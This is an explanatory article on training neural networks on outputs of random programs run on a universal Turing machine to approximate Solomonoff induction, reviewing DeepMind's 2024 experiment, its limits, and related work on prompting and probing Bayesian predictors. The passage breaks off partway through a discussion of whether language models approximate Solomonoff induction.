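# Training neural networks on universal-machine data: what it offers safety research and what it adds to AI capabilities

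## What does it mean to train a network on data from a universal machine?

To train a network on universal-machine data, researchers use a computer to generate random programs, run each one and record its output. The network then trains to predict those outputs one symbol at a time. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the technique in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They wanted to approximate Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction from the 1960s that covers every pattern a computer program can produce. This interests safety researchers because the ideal is exactly defined, while they usually have to guess at the assumptions a trained network has absorbed. It also matters for AI capabilities, because a network that could predict any computable pattern would be a very general learner.

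### Universal machines and the universal prior

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine (UTM) can run any program supplied in its input, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages are universal in the same sense. Here, "UTM data" means sequences produced by running randomly sampled programs on such a machine, with limits on program length, running time and output length. The program distribution specifies how likely each program is to be sampled.

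The choice of programs matters because data alone never determine how a pattern continues. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people would continue it with 5, but the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also produces these four numbers, and its next value is 29. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these generalisations when both fit the data. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg counts it among the basic lessons of machine learning that every learning algorithm has such biases, and that they lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. He contrasts this lesson with the hope for a universal method. In Bayesian statistics, the inductive bias is the prior, the probability that each hypothesis has before any data arrive.

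In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computable patterns at once. Take a UTM that reads its program from left to right and writes its output from left to right, never erasing anything, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses. One particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), since every toss has to land the right way. The universal prior of a sequence x is the total probability of all the programs that produce it:

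M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output starts with x

A program counts toward the sum once the machine has read all of it. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs usually dominate the sum, and a sequence with a short description gets a high probability. The length of a description depends somewhat on the choice of UTM.

Solomonoff induction is prediction by Bayesian updating on this prior. After the sequence x, the predicted probability that symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). Updating discards every program whose output does not begin with x, and each remaining program keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ). The ratio is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a next. Some programs halt or loop without printing anything more, so the shares can add up to less than one. Grau-Moya and colleagues rescale them to add up to one, as the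 outputs of a neural network do.

The main argument for this scheme is a convergence theorem. Suppose that the data come from some source μ, which may involve chance, and that a program can compute μ's probabilities. Then

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₍<t₎) − μ(a | x₍<t₎))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The term in brackets squares the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible next symbol, given the sequence so far. E averages over the sequences μ might produce, and the outer sum runs over infinitely many time steps. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the bound with a small added constant and credits it to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff.

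Because the total squared error is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The bound also limits how much error can accumulate. If the shortest program for a binary source is 100 bits long, the expected total squared error is at most about 69. A prediction that is off by 0.1 on both symbols adds 0.02 to that total, so the expected number of steps with an error at least that large is below about 3,500, however long the sequence runs. The theorem doesn't give a step after which the errors stop, and it bounds only the average over sequences. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) points out that it therefore gives no worst-case guarantee for an individual sequence.

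### Easy to sample, impossible to compute

It is easy to draw a sequence from the universal prior by running the machine on random coin tosses and recording its output. Computing a prediction is harder because it requires the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the observed sequence. Some candidate programs will always have run for a long time without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can tell whether they will eventually print it or loop forever.

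A better algorithm would not solve this problem. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. A computer can still approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so a later estimate of it can be worse than an earlier one.

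Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore work with a finite version of the prior, which they write as M with the subscripts s, L and n. It includes only programs of at most L bits, stops each after s steps, and cuts the output off at n symbols. The sum then has finitely many terms that each take finite time, so a computer could in principle calculate it, but with L at 100 there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs, too many to run in practice. Sampling still takes little compute, since each sequence requires one run of at most s steps. The finite prior approaches M as the three limits grow, and the frequencies in a large enough sample approach the finite prior.

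Because of the limits, a pattern that only emerges after step s has no weight, however short its program. Sterkenburg objects more generally that any computable approximation, whatever its limits, loses the universal reliability that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

### From samples to a trained predictor

Meta-training means training one network on sequences from many different sources, so that it learns to infer the source from the sequence so far. With UTM data the sources are programs, and training repeats four steps:

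1. Sample a program from the program distribution.
2. Run it on the UTM within the limits and record the output.
3. Have the network read the output from the start and, before each symbol, give a probability for every symbol that might come next.
4. Compute the log-loss and adjust the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to reduce it.

Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came next, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a probability of one quarter gives two, and a correct prediction made with certainty gives zero. The network's input never includes the program, and because the training data keeps coming from new programs, memorising particular outputs does little to reduce the loss. The network does best by inferring the pattern from the earlier symbols in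 the sequence. After training, the weights stay fixed but the network still adapts its predictions within each new sequence, which is called in-context learning.

Ortega and colleagues showed what this procedure leads to. Averaged over all the sampling, the log-loss of a predictor π is

−Σ P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ w(p) P(x | p)

Here w(p) is the probability of sampling program p, and P(x | p) is the probability that p produces x, so P is a weighted mixture of all the programs. This expression is smallest when π = P, a standard result in information theory, so the best possible predictor is the mixture itself. Predicting with the mixture is the same as Bayesian updating over programs with w as the prior. If w is the coin-toss distribution, the result is Solomonoff induction, or its finite version once the limits are in place. Ortega and colleagues used a UTM running on coin flips as an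 optional textbook example in 2019, five years before anyone trained a network that way.

For example, suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. The first has 10 bits and prints 01 forever. The second has 15 bits and prints 01 four times, then 1 forever. (These lengths are invented.) Their prior weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of the shorter program. The eight symbols seen so far don't change these odds, because both programs predicted all of them. The first program prints 0 next and the second prints 1, so a Bayesian predictor gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

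A network in meta-training gets the same number from frequencies in its training data. The shorter program appears there 32 times as often as the longer one, so among sequences from these two programs that begin 01010101, 32 in 33 continue with 0. The table gives the average log-loss on that next symbol for four possible predictions.

| Probability that the network gives to 0 | Average log-loss in bits |
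|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 97% (32/33) | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 0.30 |

A network that assigns too much probability to 1 incurs a little extra loss on nearly every sequence, while one that assigns too little incurs a large loss on the rare sequences that continue with 1. The average loss is lowest when the network predicts the Bayesian probability, and training can find that prediction without adding up the programs' weights.

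If the next symbol is 0, it rules out the longer program, and the predictor becomes certain of the alternating pattern. If it is 1, it rules out the shorter program, despite that program's 32-to-1 advantage in weight. The predictor then incurs a log-loss of about 5 bits on that symbol and none afterwards. More generally, a Bayesian mixture's total regret, the amount by which its log-loss exceeds that of the true source, is at most the negative logarithm of the true source's prior weight. With weights of 2^(−ℓ), this is no more than the length of the program in bits.

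Evidence can also build up gradually. Some programs copy their remaining input to the output, which is how a deterministic machine given coin tosses as input produces random-looking data. Suppose the copying instruction takes 10 bits and a program that prints 1 forever takes 15. Before any output, the odds are again 32 to 1, this time in favor of copying. But copying needs one more bit of input for every symbol it prints, so each 1 in the sequence halves its odds. After five 1s, the two explanations are equally likely, and the predicted probability of another 1 is 75%. After ten, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of the program that prints 1 forever, and the predicted probability is about 98%.

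### How far the result carries over to real networks

The mathematics describes a network that has reached the minimum of the loss. For simple sources, researchers can check whether training gets there because they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues checked this for tosses of a coin with unknown bias, where the best prediction depends only on how many heads and tails have come up. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one symbol to the next, on sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a grid closely resembling the one the theory predicts for head and tail counts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to a range of prediction tasks and simple gambling problems. The trained networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal solutions, and the internal workings of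 the two were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

UTM data are far harder, and there is no exact answer to compare the network with. Genewein and colleagues list three reasons a network's predictions can differ from those of the ideal mixture: the network may be too small to represent the mixture, the training sample is finite, and the optimisation may stop short of the minimum. The theory also covers only the kind of input the network was trained on. On any other input, including sequences longer than those in training, the predictions depend on how the particular network generalises.

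With those reservations, meta-training ties a network's inductive bias to a prior that researchers have written down. This is the basis for the first claim about the technique, that an explicit prior makes a model's biases easier to study. In partial support, Sterkenburg argues that a Bayesian analysis locates a learner's restrictive assumptions in its prior, and that researchers should work to understand which data those assumptions suit, though he doubts that Solomonoff induction itself explains much about deep networks. For a language model trained on internet text, the prior is implicit, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard even to define what a "task" is in such data. With UTM data, researchers can inspect the program distribution and compare the network's behaviour with it. This might help them audit a model for safety, but that is a further inference, and it depends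 on how closely real networks follow the mixture.

The second claim is that training towards a universal prior is a route to more general learners. Grau-Moya and colleagues, who originated the technique, wrote that broad exposure to computable patterns could lead to "universal" representations and bring the field closer to artificial general intelligence. They also expected that UTM data, scaled up and mixed with existing datasets, could improve future sequence models. If they are right, work on the technique carries a capabilities risk, because research meant to improve understanding would also speed up the building of more powerful general AI.

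## What did the 2024 DeepMind experiment find?

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of generated data. For one kind, researchers can calculate the best possible predictor exactly, and the largest networks matched it. They can't do this for UTM data, and the evidence that the networks came close to Solomonoff induction on that data is much weaker. The team released a preprint in January 2024 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

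### The BrainPhoque machine

In most programming languages, a random string of symbols is a syntax error. The team needed a universal machine that could run any random string of instructions, so they built BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimalist 1993 language Brainfuck. BrainPhoque has seven instructions, a row of memory cells that all start at zero, a pointer to one of the cells, and an output tape that programs can only write to.

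| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the left or right |
| `+` and `-` | Add one to the current cell or subtract one from it |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the instructions between the brackets until a pass would start with the current cell at zero |
| `.` | Copy the current cell to the output |

Each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 16, so the output has 17 possible symbols. Adding one to 16 returns the cell to 0. The program `+[.]` sets a cell to 1 and prints 1 forever. The program `+[.+]` prints the numbers from 1 to 16 and leaves the loop when the cell returns to 0. The team gave each program 200 memory cells and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols.

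The software writes each program while running it. Whenever execution reaches a point with no instruction yet, it picks one of the seven instructions at random, so it wastes no computation on code that the program would skip. It ignores unmatched closing brackets. A program of ℓ instructions has a probability of 7^(−ℓ), which plays the role of 2^(−ℓ) in the binary version of the universal prior. For example, the four-instruction program `+[.]` has a probability of 1 in 2,401.

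The original language has an eighth instruction that reads input. A machine that follows Solomonoff's definition would use it to read the coin tosses that some programs copy to the output. The team left this instruction out for simplicity and notes that the data therefore cover essentially only deterministic sequences.

Most random programs also produce uninteresting output. The team counted an output as interesting if it reached the full 256 symbols, came from a program of no more than 100 instructions after tidying, and did not mostly repeat itself at a fixed interval. Only about 1 program in 5,000 passed. A test set of 6,000 sequences would therefore contain one or two interesting ones, so average scores on UTM data are a poor measure of how the networks handle complex patterns. The team built a sampler that raised the share to 2.5%, relying on their theorem that, under mild conditions,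 the program distribution can change without losing universality. But they had not retrained the networks on the sampler's output when the ICML version appeared.

### Networks and training

The team compared five standard architectures, each in a small, medium and large size. The architectures differ mainly in how they store earlier input.

| Architecture | Memory | Parameters, small | Parameters, medium | Parameters, large |
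|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (RNN) | An internal state, updated at every symbol | 898 | 7,554 | 182,274 |
| LSTM | An internal state with gates that control what it keeps | 2,466 | 19,970 | 477,954 |
| Stack-RNN | An RNN with an external stack, where the last item in is the first out | 1,147 | 8,532 | 188,061 |
| Tape-RNN | An RNN with an external tape that it can move along | 6,717 | 21,592 | 224,931 |
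| Transformer | Direct access to all the earlier symbols | 6,498 | 199,170 | 4,733,442 |

Language models at the time already had billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so even the largest network here was tiny by comparison. The large Transformer had about ten times as many parameters as the large LSTM, so a gap between the two could reflect size as well as design. The paper says that parameter counts are a poor basis for comparing architectures, and that the sizes were chosen to compare performance within each one.

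Each network trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, in 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each. The team trained every network three times from different random starting weights, which gave 45 trained networks for each data source. When a program printed fewer than 256 symbols, the team filled the rest of the sequence with arbitrary symbols and left those symbols out of the log-loss. This steers the network towards the rescaled version of the universal prior.

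They then tested the networks on 6,000 sequences of the training length and on sequences of 1,024 symbols. They mainly measured cumulative regret, the total regret over a sequence.

### A test with a known answer

The simplest data came from variable-order Markov sources, which produce zeros and ones. The probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter can vary. For example, a source might have a 20% chance of producing a 1 after a 0, 90% after 01, and 50% after 11. The team generated these sources at random, with rules that used at most the last 24 bits.

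Context tree weighting, an algorithm from the 1990s, computes the Bayesian mixture over all such sources exactly and quickly, so no predictor can achieve lower average regret on this data. Its regret is still above zero because even a perfect Bayesian predictor has to learn from the sequence which source produced it.

The large Transformer matched context tree weighting, and the large LSTM came close. In the plotted example, the Transformer's predictions overlap almost completely with the exact Bayesian ones. Larger networks did better in every architecture. The plain RNNs and the Tape-RNNs did worst, and the authors suspect that the Tape-RNNs never learned to use their tape.

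This is the strongest result in the paper. But a network whose log-loss is only close to the minimum can still differ from the Bayesian mixture on rare sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their models performed poorly when the relevant context was of medium length. Contexts of 11 bits or more were too rare to measure reliably.

The data were also easier than the 24-bit limit suggests. Under the team's sampling rule, half of all sources ignore the past and behave like a single biased coin. And the team had chosen the network sizes in pilot runs on this same data, enlarging the LSTM and the Transformer until they fitted it well. The match shows that ordinary training can produce a near-exact Bayesian predictor for a fairly rich family of sources, but not that networks of the same size can do so for arbitrary programs.

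### Fifteen algorithmic tasks

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks computational problems by the kind of memory they require, from a fixed number of internal states at the bottom to an unlimited tape at the top. The team took 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues had used in 2022, all from lower levels of the hierarchy. Four of them, such as checking whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, need only a fixed number of states. Four others, such as reversing a string, need a stack. The other seven, including binary addition, square roots and sorting, need a finite tape.

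In the 2024 experiment, one network learned all 15 tasks at once, whereas each network in the 2022 work learned a single task. Every sequence consisted of input-output pairs from one task, and the network had to work out the task from the earlier pairs. The team scored only the output symbols, because the inputs were mostly random and therefore unpredictable.

Regret and accuracy improved with size in every architecture, and the large Transformer was the best by a clear margin. The authors conclude that the networks, especially Transformers, can reason algorithmically "to some extent". However, the networks had trained on these same tasks, so the result concerns recognising and carrying out familiar algorithms. None of the tasks is at the top level of the hierarchy, where the authors place any reasonable approximation to Solomonoff induction.

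### UTM data and the Solomonoff bound

BrainPhoque's programs are deterministic, so a predictor that knew the program would predict every symbol with probability one and have zero log-loss. A network's regret on this data is therefore its total log-loss. The natural comparison is the total log-loss of Solomonoff induction on the same sequences, but that can't be computed, so the team calculated an upper bound on it.

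Suppose that program q produced a sequence. The ideal predictor's log-loss depends on the total probability of all the programs that print the same symbols. Leaving out all but one of those programs can only lower the total probability, and so raise the log-loss:

−log₂ Σ 7^(−ℓ(p)) ≤ ℓ(q̃) × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 × ℓ(q̃)

The sum is over every program p with the same output as q. Here q̃ is a tidied version of q, and ℓ(q̃) is the number of instructions in it. Tidying removes unnecessary brackets, pairs of instructions that cancel out (such as `+-`), and any instructions that first ran after the program had output its last symbol. It often shortens a program by a third.

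Every architecture had regret below this bound at every size, and larger networks generally had lower regret. The authors call this non-trivial because the bound uses the program behind each sequence, which the networks never receive. But the bound grows with the full length of that program, and a good predictor can have lower regret because other programs produce the same output.

A sequence of 256 ones shows the difference. If the sampled program was `+[.]`, the bound is 4 × 2.81, or 11.2 bits. If it was `+[..]`, which prints the same thing, the tidying rules remove nothing and the bound rises to 14.0 bits. The ideal predictor's log-loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the output. The programs `+.[.]`, `>+[.]` and `<+[.]` also print nothing but ones. The combined probability of these five programs brings the ideal log-loss down to 10.6 bits, and longer programs reduce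 it further. The authors describe the bound as "quite loose" and say a much better one would probably take far more computation.

Beating a loose bound doesn't show that a network is close to the ideal. On average, no predictor can have a lower log-loss than the mixture that generated the data, so the three quantities must come in this order:

log-loss of the ideal ≤ log-loss of the network < upper bound

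Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bound is 60 bits and a network scores 40. The experiment can't distinguish between an ideal score of 39, which would mean the network has learned nearly everything there is to learn, and an ideal score of 5, which would mean it is missing most of the structure in the data.

What matters is the distance between the network and the ideal. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an exact formula for it, in a more general setting where an agent acts and predicts the responses. When there is only one possible action, the formula covers ordinary sequence prediction:

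expected log-loss of the network − expected log-loss of the ideal = D(ideal ‖ network)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The formula requires both terms on the left, but on UTM data researchers have only an estimate of the network's term. Suwandi notes that neither a low measured loss nor coming close to the best model within a restricted family shows that the divergence is small. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related objection about neural predictors in general, arguing that a model can compress data very well by exploiting statistical regularities without weighting programs by their length as the universal prior does.

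Grau-Moya and colleagues don't report how a simple baseline, such as a basic compression program or a predictor that only looks for repeated blocks, would have scored on the UTM data. Most of the outputs are highly regular, so such a baseline might have beaten the bound too.

The other UTM results have the same weakness. All the networks reached "fairly good accuracy", and a close-up plot shows the scores on a scale from 90% to 100%, but one would expect high accuracy on repetitive sequences. Regret also rose with the length of the underlying program. Solomonoff induction would show that pattern, but so would many simpler predictors, because longer programs tend to produce less regular output.

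### Transfer to other data

If UTM data teaches general skills, a network trained on it should do better on data it wasn't trained on. To test this, the team ran the UTM-trained networks on 3,000 sequences from the other two sources, without further training. For the Markov sources, they first trained new LSTMs and Transformers on a two-symbol version of BrainPhoque so the alphabets would match.

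Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs to the Markov sources. The paper's discussion of these results opens with the word "remarkably", and its conclusion refers to "a broad set of transferable patterns". The caption under the charts more modestly describes the Transformers' gain on the algorithmic tasks as "a small increase in accuracy". The authors report the results only in charts, without exact figures.

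The experiment compared the trained networks with a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, which is easy to beat. Many of the algorithmic tasks use only a few of the 17 symbols, so a network could beat uniform guessing just by expecting recent symbols to recur. On the Markov data, where half of the sources are biased coins, counting zeros and ones would help. A more demanding test would compare UTM training with the same amount of training on simpler artificial data, but the paper doesn't include one. The experiment shows that something carried over from random programs to other sequences, but not whether the machine's universality had anything to do with it.

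### Sequences longer than those in training

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' predictions got worse very quickly after symbol 256, where the training sequences had ended. This happened at every model size and on all three data sources. Their regret was often ten times that of the other architectures. LSTMs handled the longer sequences best, though the paper reports that every architecture got worse to some degree.

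"Learning Universal Predictors" attributes the Transformer's poor performance on longer sequences mainly to positional encodings, the signals that mark each symbol's place in the input. Training sequences had no positions beyond 256, so the network couldn't learn what the signals for later positions mean. An LSTM doesn't need these signals because it reads one symbol at a time.

Solomonoff induction has no length cut-off, since its convergence theorem covers sequences of any length. The Transformers may have approximated a Bayesian mixture over the first 256 symbols, but they had not learned an updating rule that works at any length. Anyone predicting a Transformer's behaviour from its training prior could rely on that prior only within the training length.

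### What the authors say the work is for

Grau-Moya and colleagues present the work as a step towards more general learners, and their introduction expresses hope for artificial general intelligence. They cite large language models as support for their premise that increasingly universal models need large architectures and large amounts of diverse data. They also suggest that in-context learning in those models may be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, an idea that the researcher Cole Wyeth later tested on GPT-2.

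They also explain why UTM data can't simply replace human text. People write books, code and conversations about things that matter to them, and a random program is very unlikely to produce anything similar. The team therefore planned to adjust the program distribution to make the outputs "more human-aligned". Here the phrase means more relevant to the tasks people want done, not that an AI system shares human values. They liken training on such data to data augmentation, the common practice of enlarging a dataset with artificial examples. They published the code for their data generators.

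Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) uses a different type of Turing machine, whose output counts only if the machine halts. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a second network learns to write the programs.

The main limitation is that the researchers "cannot guarantee" that the networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction. "Learning Universal Predictors" also calls it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. One obstacle is depth, because a network that imitated programs in the most direct way would need about one layer per step of computation. The large Transformer had 6 layers, while the programs ran for up to 1,000 steps. The researchers hope that networks can find shortcuts, as earlier research suggests Transformers do for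 simpler machines. They leave open how to build universal datasets that are both efficient and relevant, and how to design universal architectures that are easy to train.

Neither version of the paper presents the work as safety research, proposes using the known prior to audit a model, or assesses the capabilities risk of more general learners. The January preprint has no impact statement. The ICML version has a two-sentence statement, which says that the goal of the work is to advance machine learning and that there are many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

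## What can researchers check when the prior is known?

When researchers define the source of a network's training data, they can often calculate what a perfect learner would predict from the same input. They can't do this for a model trained on internet text, because no one knows the distribution that produced the text. Most checks that rely on a known source have used one far simpler than a UTM, such as a biased coin, and only a few would benefit from a universal source.

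### Comparing behaviour with a computed ideal

Mikulik and colleagues compared small trained LSTMs with Bayes-optimal solutions on 14 tasks. Ten were prediction tasks. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to learn which machine was better while earning as much as it could. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten networks per task.

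For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' predictions and the ideal ones. For the slot machines, where several strategies can be equally good, they compared winnings instead. The networks closely matched the ideal on both measures. Training runs that started from different random weights behaved differently at first and then converged on the same solution, which a loss curve alone can't show.

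When the source is known, researchers can also check whether a network has learned the prior they intended. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a 2023 DeepMind experiment with coins whose bias changed at unannounced moments, which were chosen by one of several rules. Networks trained under one rule predicted optimally on data from that rule and less well on data from another. The exact Bayesian algorithm for the first rule behaves the same way. This is good evidence that the training source sets the inductive bias, at least for inputs like those in training.

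Neither experiment needed a universal machine, and using one would have made the comparison harder. Exact predictors exist for coins, for coins that change, and for the Markov sources of the 2024 experiment, but not for UTM data. But for common openings, researchers could estimate the ideal prediction by counting how often each symbol comes next. If one UTM sequence in 1,000 has a particular opening, the 64 million sequences each network trained on in 2024 would include about 64,000 with that opening, enough to estimate the ideal probability of the next symbol to within about half a percentage point. Counting doesn't work for rare openings, and the outputs of most complex programs start with those.

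### Explaining why a prompt works

A prompt is an input placed before the main task to steer a trained model without changing its weights. For a Bayesian predictor, the prompt is evidence about which source is generating the data. Its effect therefore depends on which sources were in the training data, and users of commercial language models don't know what those sources were.

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts on predictors with known training sources. In one case, each training sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. The natural prompt for making the predictor behave as if it faced the 70% coin is ten tosses with seven heads. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

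| Prompt | Odds in favour of the 70% coin |
|---|---|
| 7 heads and 3 tails | 339 to 1 |
| 5 heads | 525 to 1 |
| 10 heads | about 276,000 to 1 |

Five heads are more effective than ten realistic tosses, and ten heads are the best prompt of that length. For the predictor, a row of heads is strong evidence of the 70% coin, so it then predicts heads 70% of the time. Someone who didn't know the training source would probably read the same prompt as a request for more heads.

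The team tried every possible sequence up to a maximum length on more than 1,000 predictors and found more than 250,000 optimal prompts of this kind. When every bias had been equally likely in training, the best prompts had roughly the target share of heads, provided that the prompts and the sequences to be predicted were long enough. When some biases had been more likely than others, the share moved away from the target again. Even an exhaustive search often missed the best prompt when the team scored prompts on a limited sample of target data, and a larger sample didn't always help.

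Wenliang and colleagues then tested a common way of prompting language models, showing them examples of expert behavior. They generated records of players of varying skill on two slot machines and trained predictors to imitate whichever player they were shown. The prompt held eight actions with their rewards, and the predictor then played 300 rounds on new machines. Prompting with records of the most skilled player led to lower winnings than the optimal prompts did, and lower even than a handmade prompt in which the player stuck with the better machine. The optimal prompts also showed little exploration, which the team could explain only because it knew the training data.

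They also tested language models on film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate prompts, and measured how well each prompt prepared a model to predict positive or negative reviews. The best prompt for predicting a positive review was not always positive, and it varied with the model. The search seldom identified the best prompt when it used 250 reviews, and it needed about 1,700 to do so half the time. These results resemble the coin results and may be related to them, but the team had no ideal predictor for film reviews and didn't claim to predict one set of results from the other.

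A known source can also show that no ordinary prompt will work. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained an LSTM and a Transformer on coins of every bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. They then tried to adapt each network to two targets:

- a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time
- a mixture in which half of the sequences come from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin

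The theory predicts that prompting can work for the single coin but cannot work for the mixture. After a prompt with h heads and t tails, the ideal predictor's posterior distribution over the bias has a single peak, and its probability of heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). A long run of tosses with 20% heads moves the peak to 0.2 and narrows it. The mixture requires two peaks with nothing between them, which no sequence of tosses can produce. Three heads and three tails, for example, put the peak at 0.5, a bias that no coin in the mixture has.

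The experiments agreed with the theory on the mixture. The team tried every six-toss prompt, as well as "soft" prompts made of six vectors of numbers, which an optimiser chooses and which need not correspond to any symbol. None of these prompts reached the best possible performance, and neither did soft prompts of 25 vectors. Adjusting the network's weights did reach it. On the single coin, soft prompts reached the best possible performance, but even the best six-toss prompt fell short.

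The theory doesn't cover soft prompts, because a Bayesian predictor has no rule for inputs that are not symbols. Soft prompts had a surprisingly large effect even on an untrained Transformer with random weights, bringing it close to the optimum on the mixture for sequences of up to 50 tosses. This behaviour can't have come from a training prior, because the network had none. Researchers would therefore have missed it if they had relied on the known prior to work out everything an input could make a network do.

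These studies needed only a coin as their data source, and a universal source would have made their exact calculations impossible. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* lists as open the question of whether a fairly short prompt can always steer Solomonoff induction to optimal predictions on a chosen task, and studying that question would require a universal source.

### Looking for an ideal predictor's beliefs inside a network

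Two networks can make the same predictions but compute them differently. If researchers know the source, they know what an ideal predictor must track and can look for it in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the input.

To predict coin flips, a network needs only the counts of heads and tails, but a hidden Markov model requires more. This kind of source has an internal state that changes at random, and an observer sees only the symbols it produces. Suppose the state is A or B, with equal probability at the start. A produces a 1 with probability 90%, B produces a 1 with probability 10%, and after each symbol the state switches with probability 20%. The ideal predictor gives state A a probability of about 34% after the symbols 1, 0 and about 66% after 0, 1. A network that only counted symbols would make the same prediction after both sequences, so it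 would predict badly.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Researchers can compute every point the ideal predictor would visit and see what pattern the points form. They can then fit a map from the network's activations to the triangle and check whether the same pattern appears on new sequences.

Mikulik and colleagues made a similar comparison for coins, slot machines and their other tasks. They trained a small network to translate the LSTM's memory state into the ideal predictor's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. Then they checked whether the translated state produced the same output as the original. This check matters because a translation can preserve information that the LSTM never uses.

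The translation from the LSTM to the ideal predictor worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate. The authors suspect that the LSTM stores more information than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they lead to the same state in the ideal predictor, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states. A translation from the ideal predictor's single state can't produce both. Training rewards good predictions, not discarding irrelevant details.

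The memory states of untrained LSTMs often matched the ideal states about as closely as those of trained networks did. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every input history its own memory state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. So finding the ideal belief in a network's activations doesn't prove that the network computes with it. Researchers using this method need to compare the trained network with an untrained one and check outputs as well as states.

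A hidden Markov model suits this work better than a UTM, because the ideal belief about UTM data is spread over an enormous number of programs. But UTM data are useful in another way, because whoever generates them also runs the programs and can record the contents of each memory cell and the position of the pointer at every step. Researchers could test whether a network that sees only the output reconstructs any of these. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that a model trained only on lists of Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board. With random programs, the same test would cover thousands of mechanisms instead of the rules of one game. It would still measure only whether the network tracks the program that ran, not whether it assigns the right probability to each candidate program.

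### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

If ordinary language models already approximated Solomonoff induction, researchers could learn something about them from what is known about this ideal. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that Transformers approximate it better than any other existing prediction method. They hope researchers could explain a model's output by finding the programs it has in effect combined and the weight it gives to each.

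Young and Witbrock base their case on earlier findings that suitably constructed Transformers can imitate any Turing machine and that large random networks contain smaller subnetworks that learn well on their own. They suggest that training may select useful programs from those already present in a random network, much as Solomonoff induction keeps the programs that fit the data. They also present evidence against this. Transformers do worse on tasks that need more powerful kinds of memory, and those in the 2024 DeepMind experiment failed on long sequences. As an alternative, they suggest that Transformers may mix simpler machines with a fixed number of states. They ran no experiments to decide between these hypotheses. They admit that the promised explanations depend on Solomonoff induction being easier to explain than a Transformer, and that it would still be difficult to work out what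 a given program is for.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make a stronger claim. They present it as a theorem that training a language model approximates the universal prior. Their argument turns the model into a set of programs. Each program contains a text x, compressed with the help of the model's predictions, and a random seed for generating a continuation. These are some of the programs that produce x, so their total weight, written M̄(x), can't exceed the full sum:

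M̄(x) ≤ M(x)

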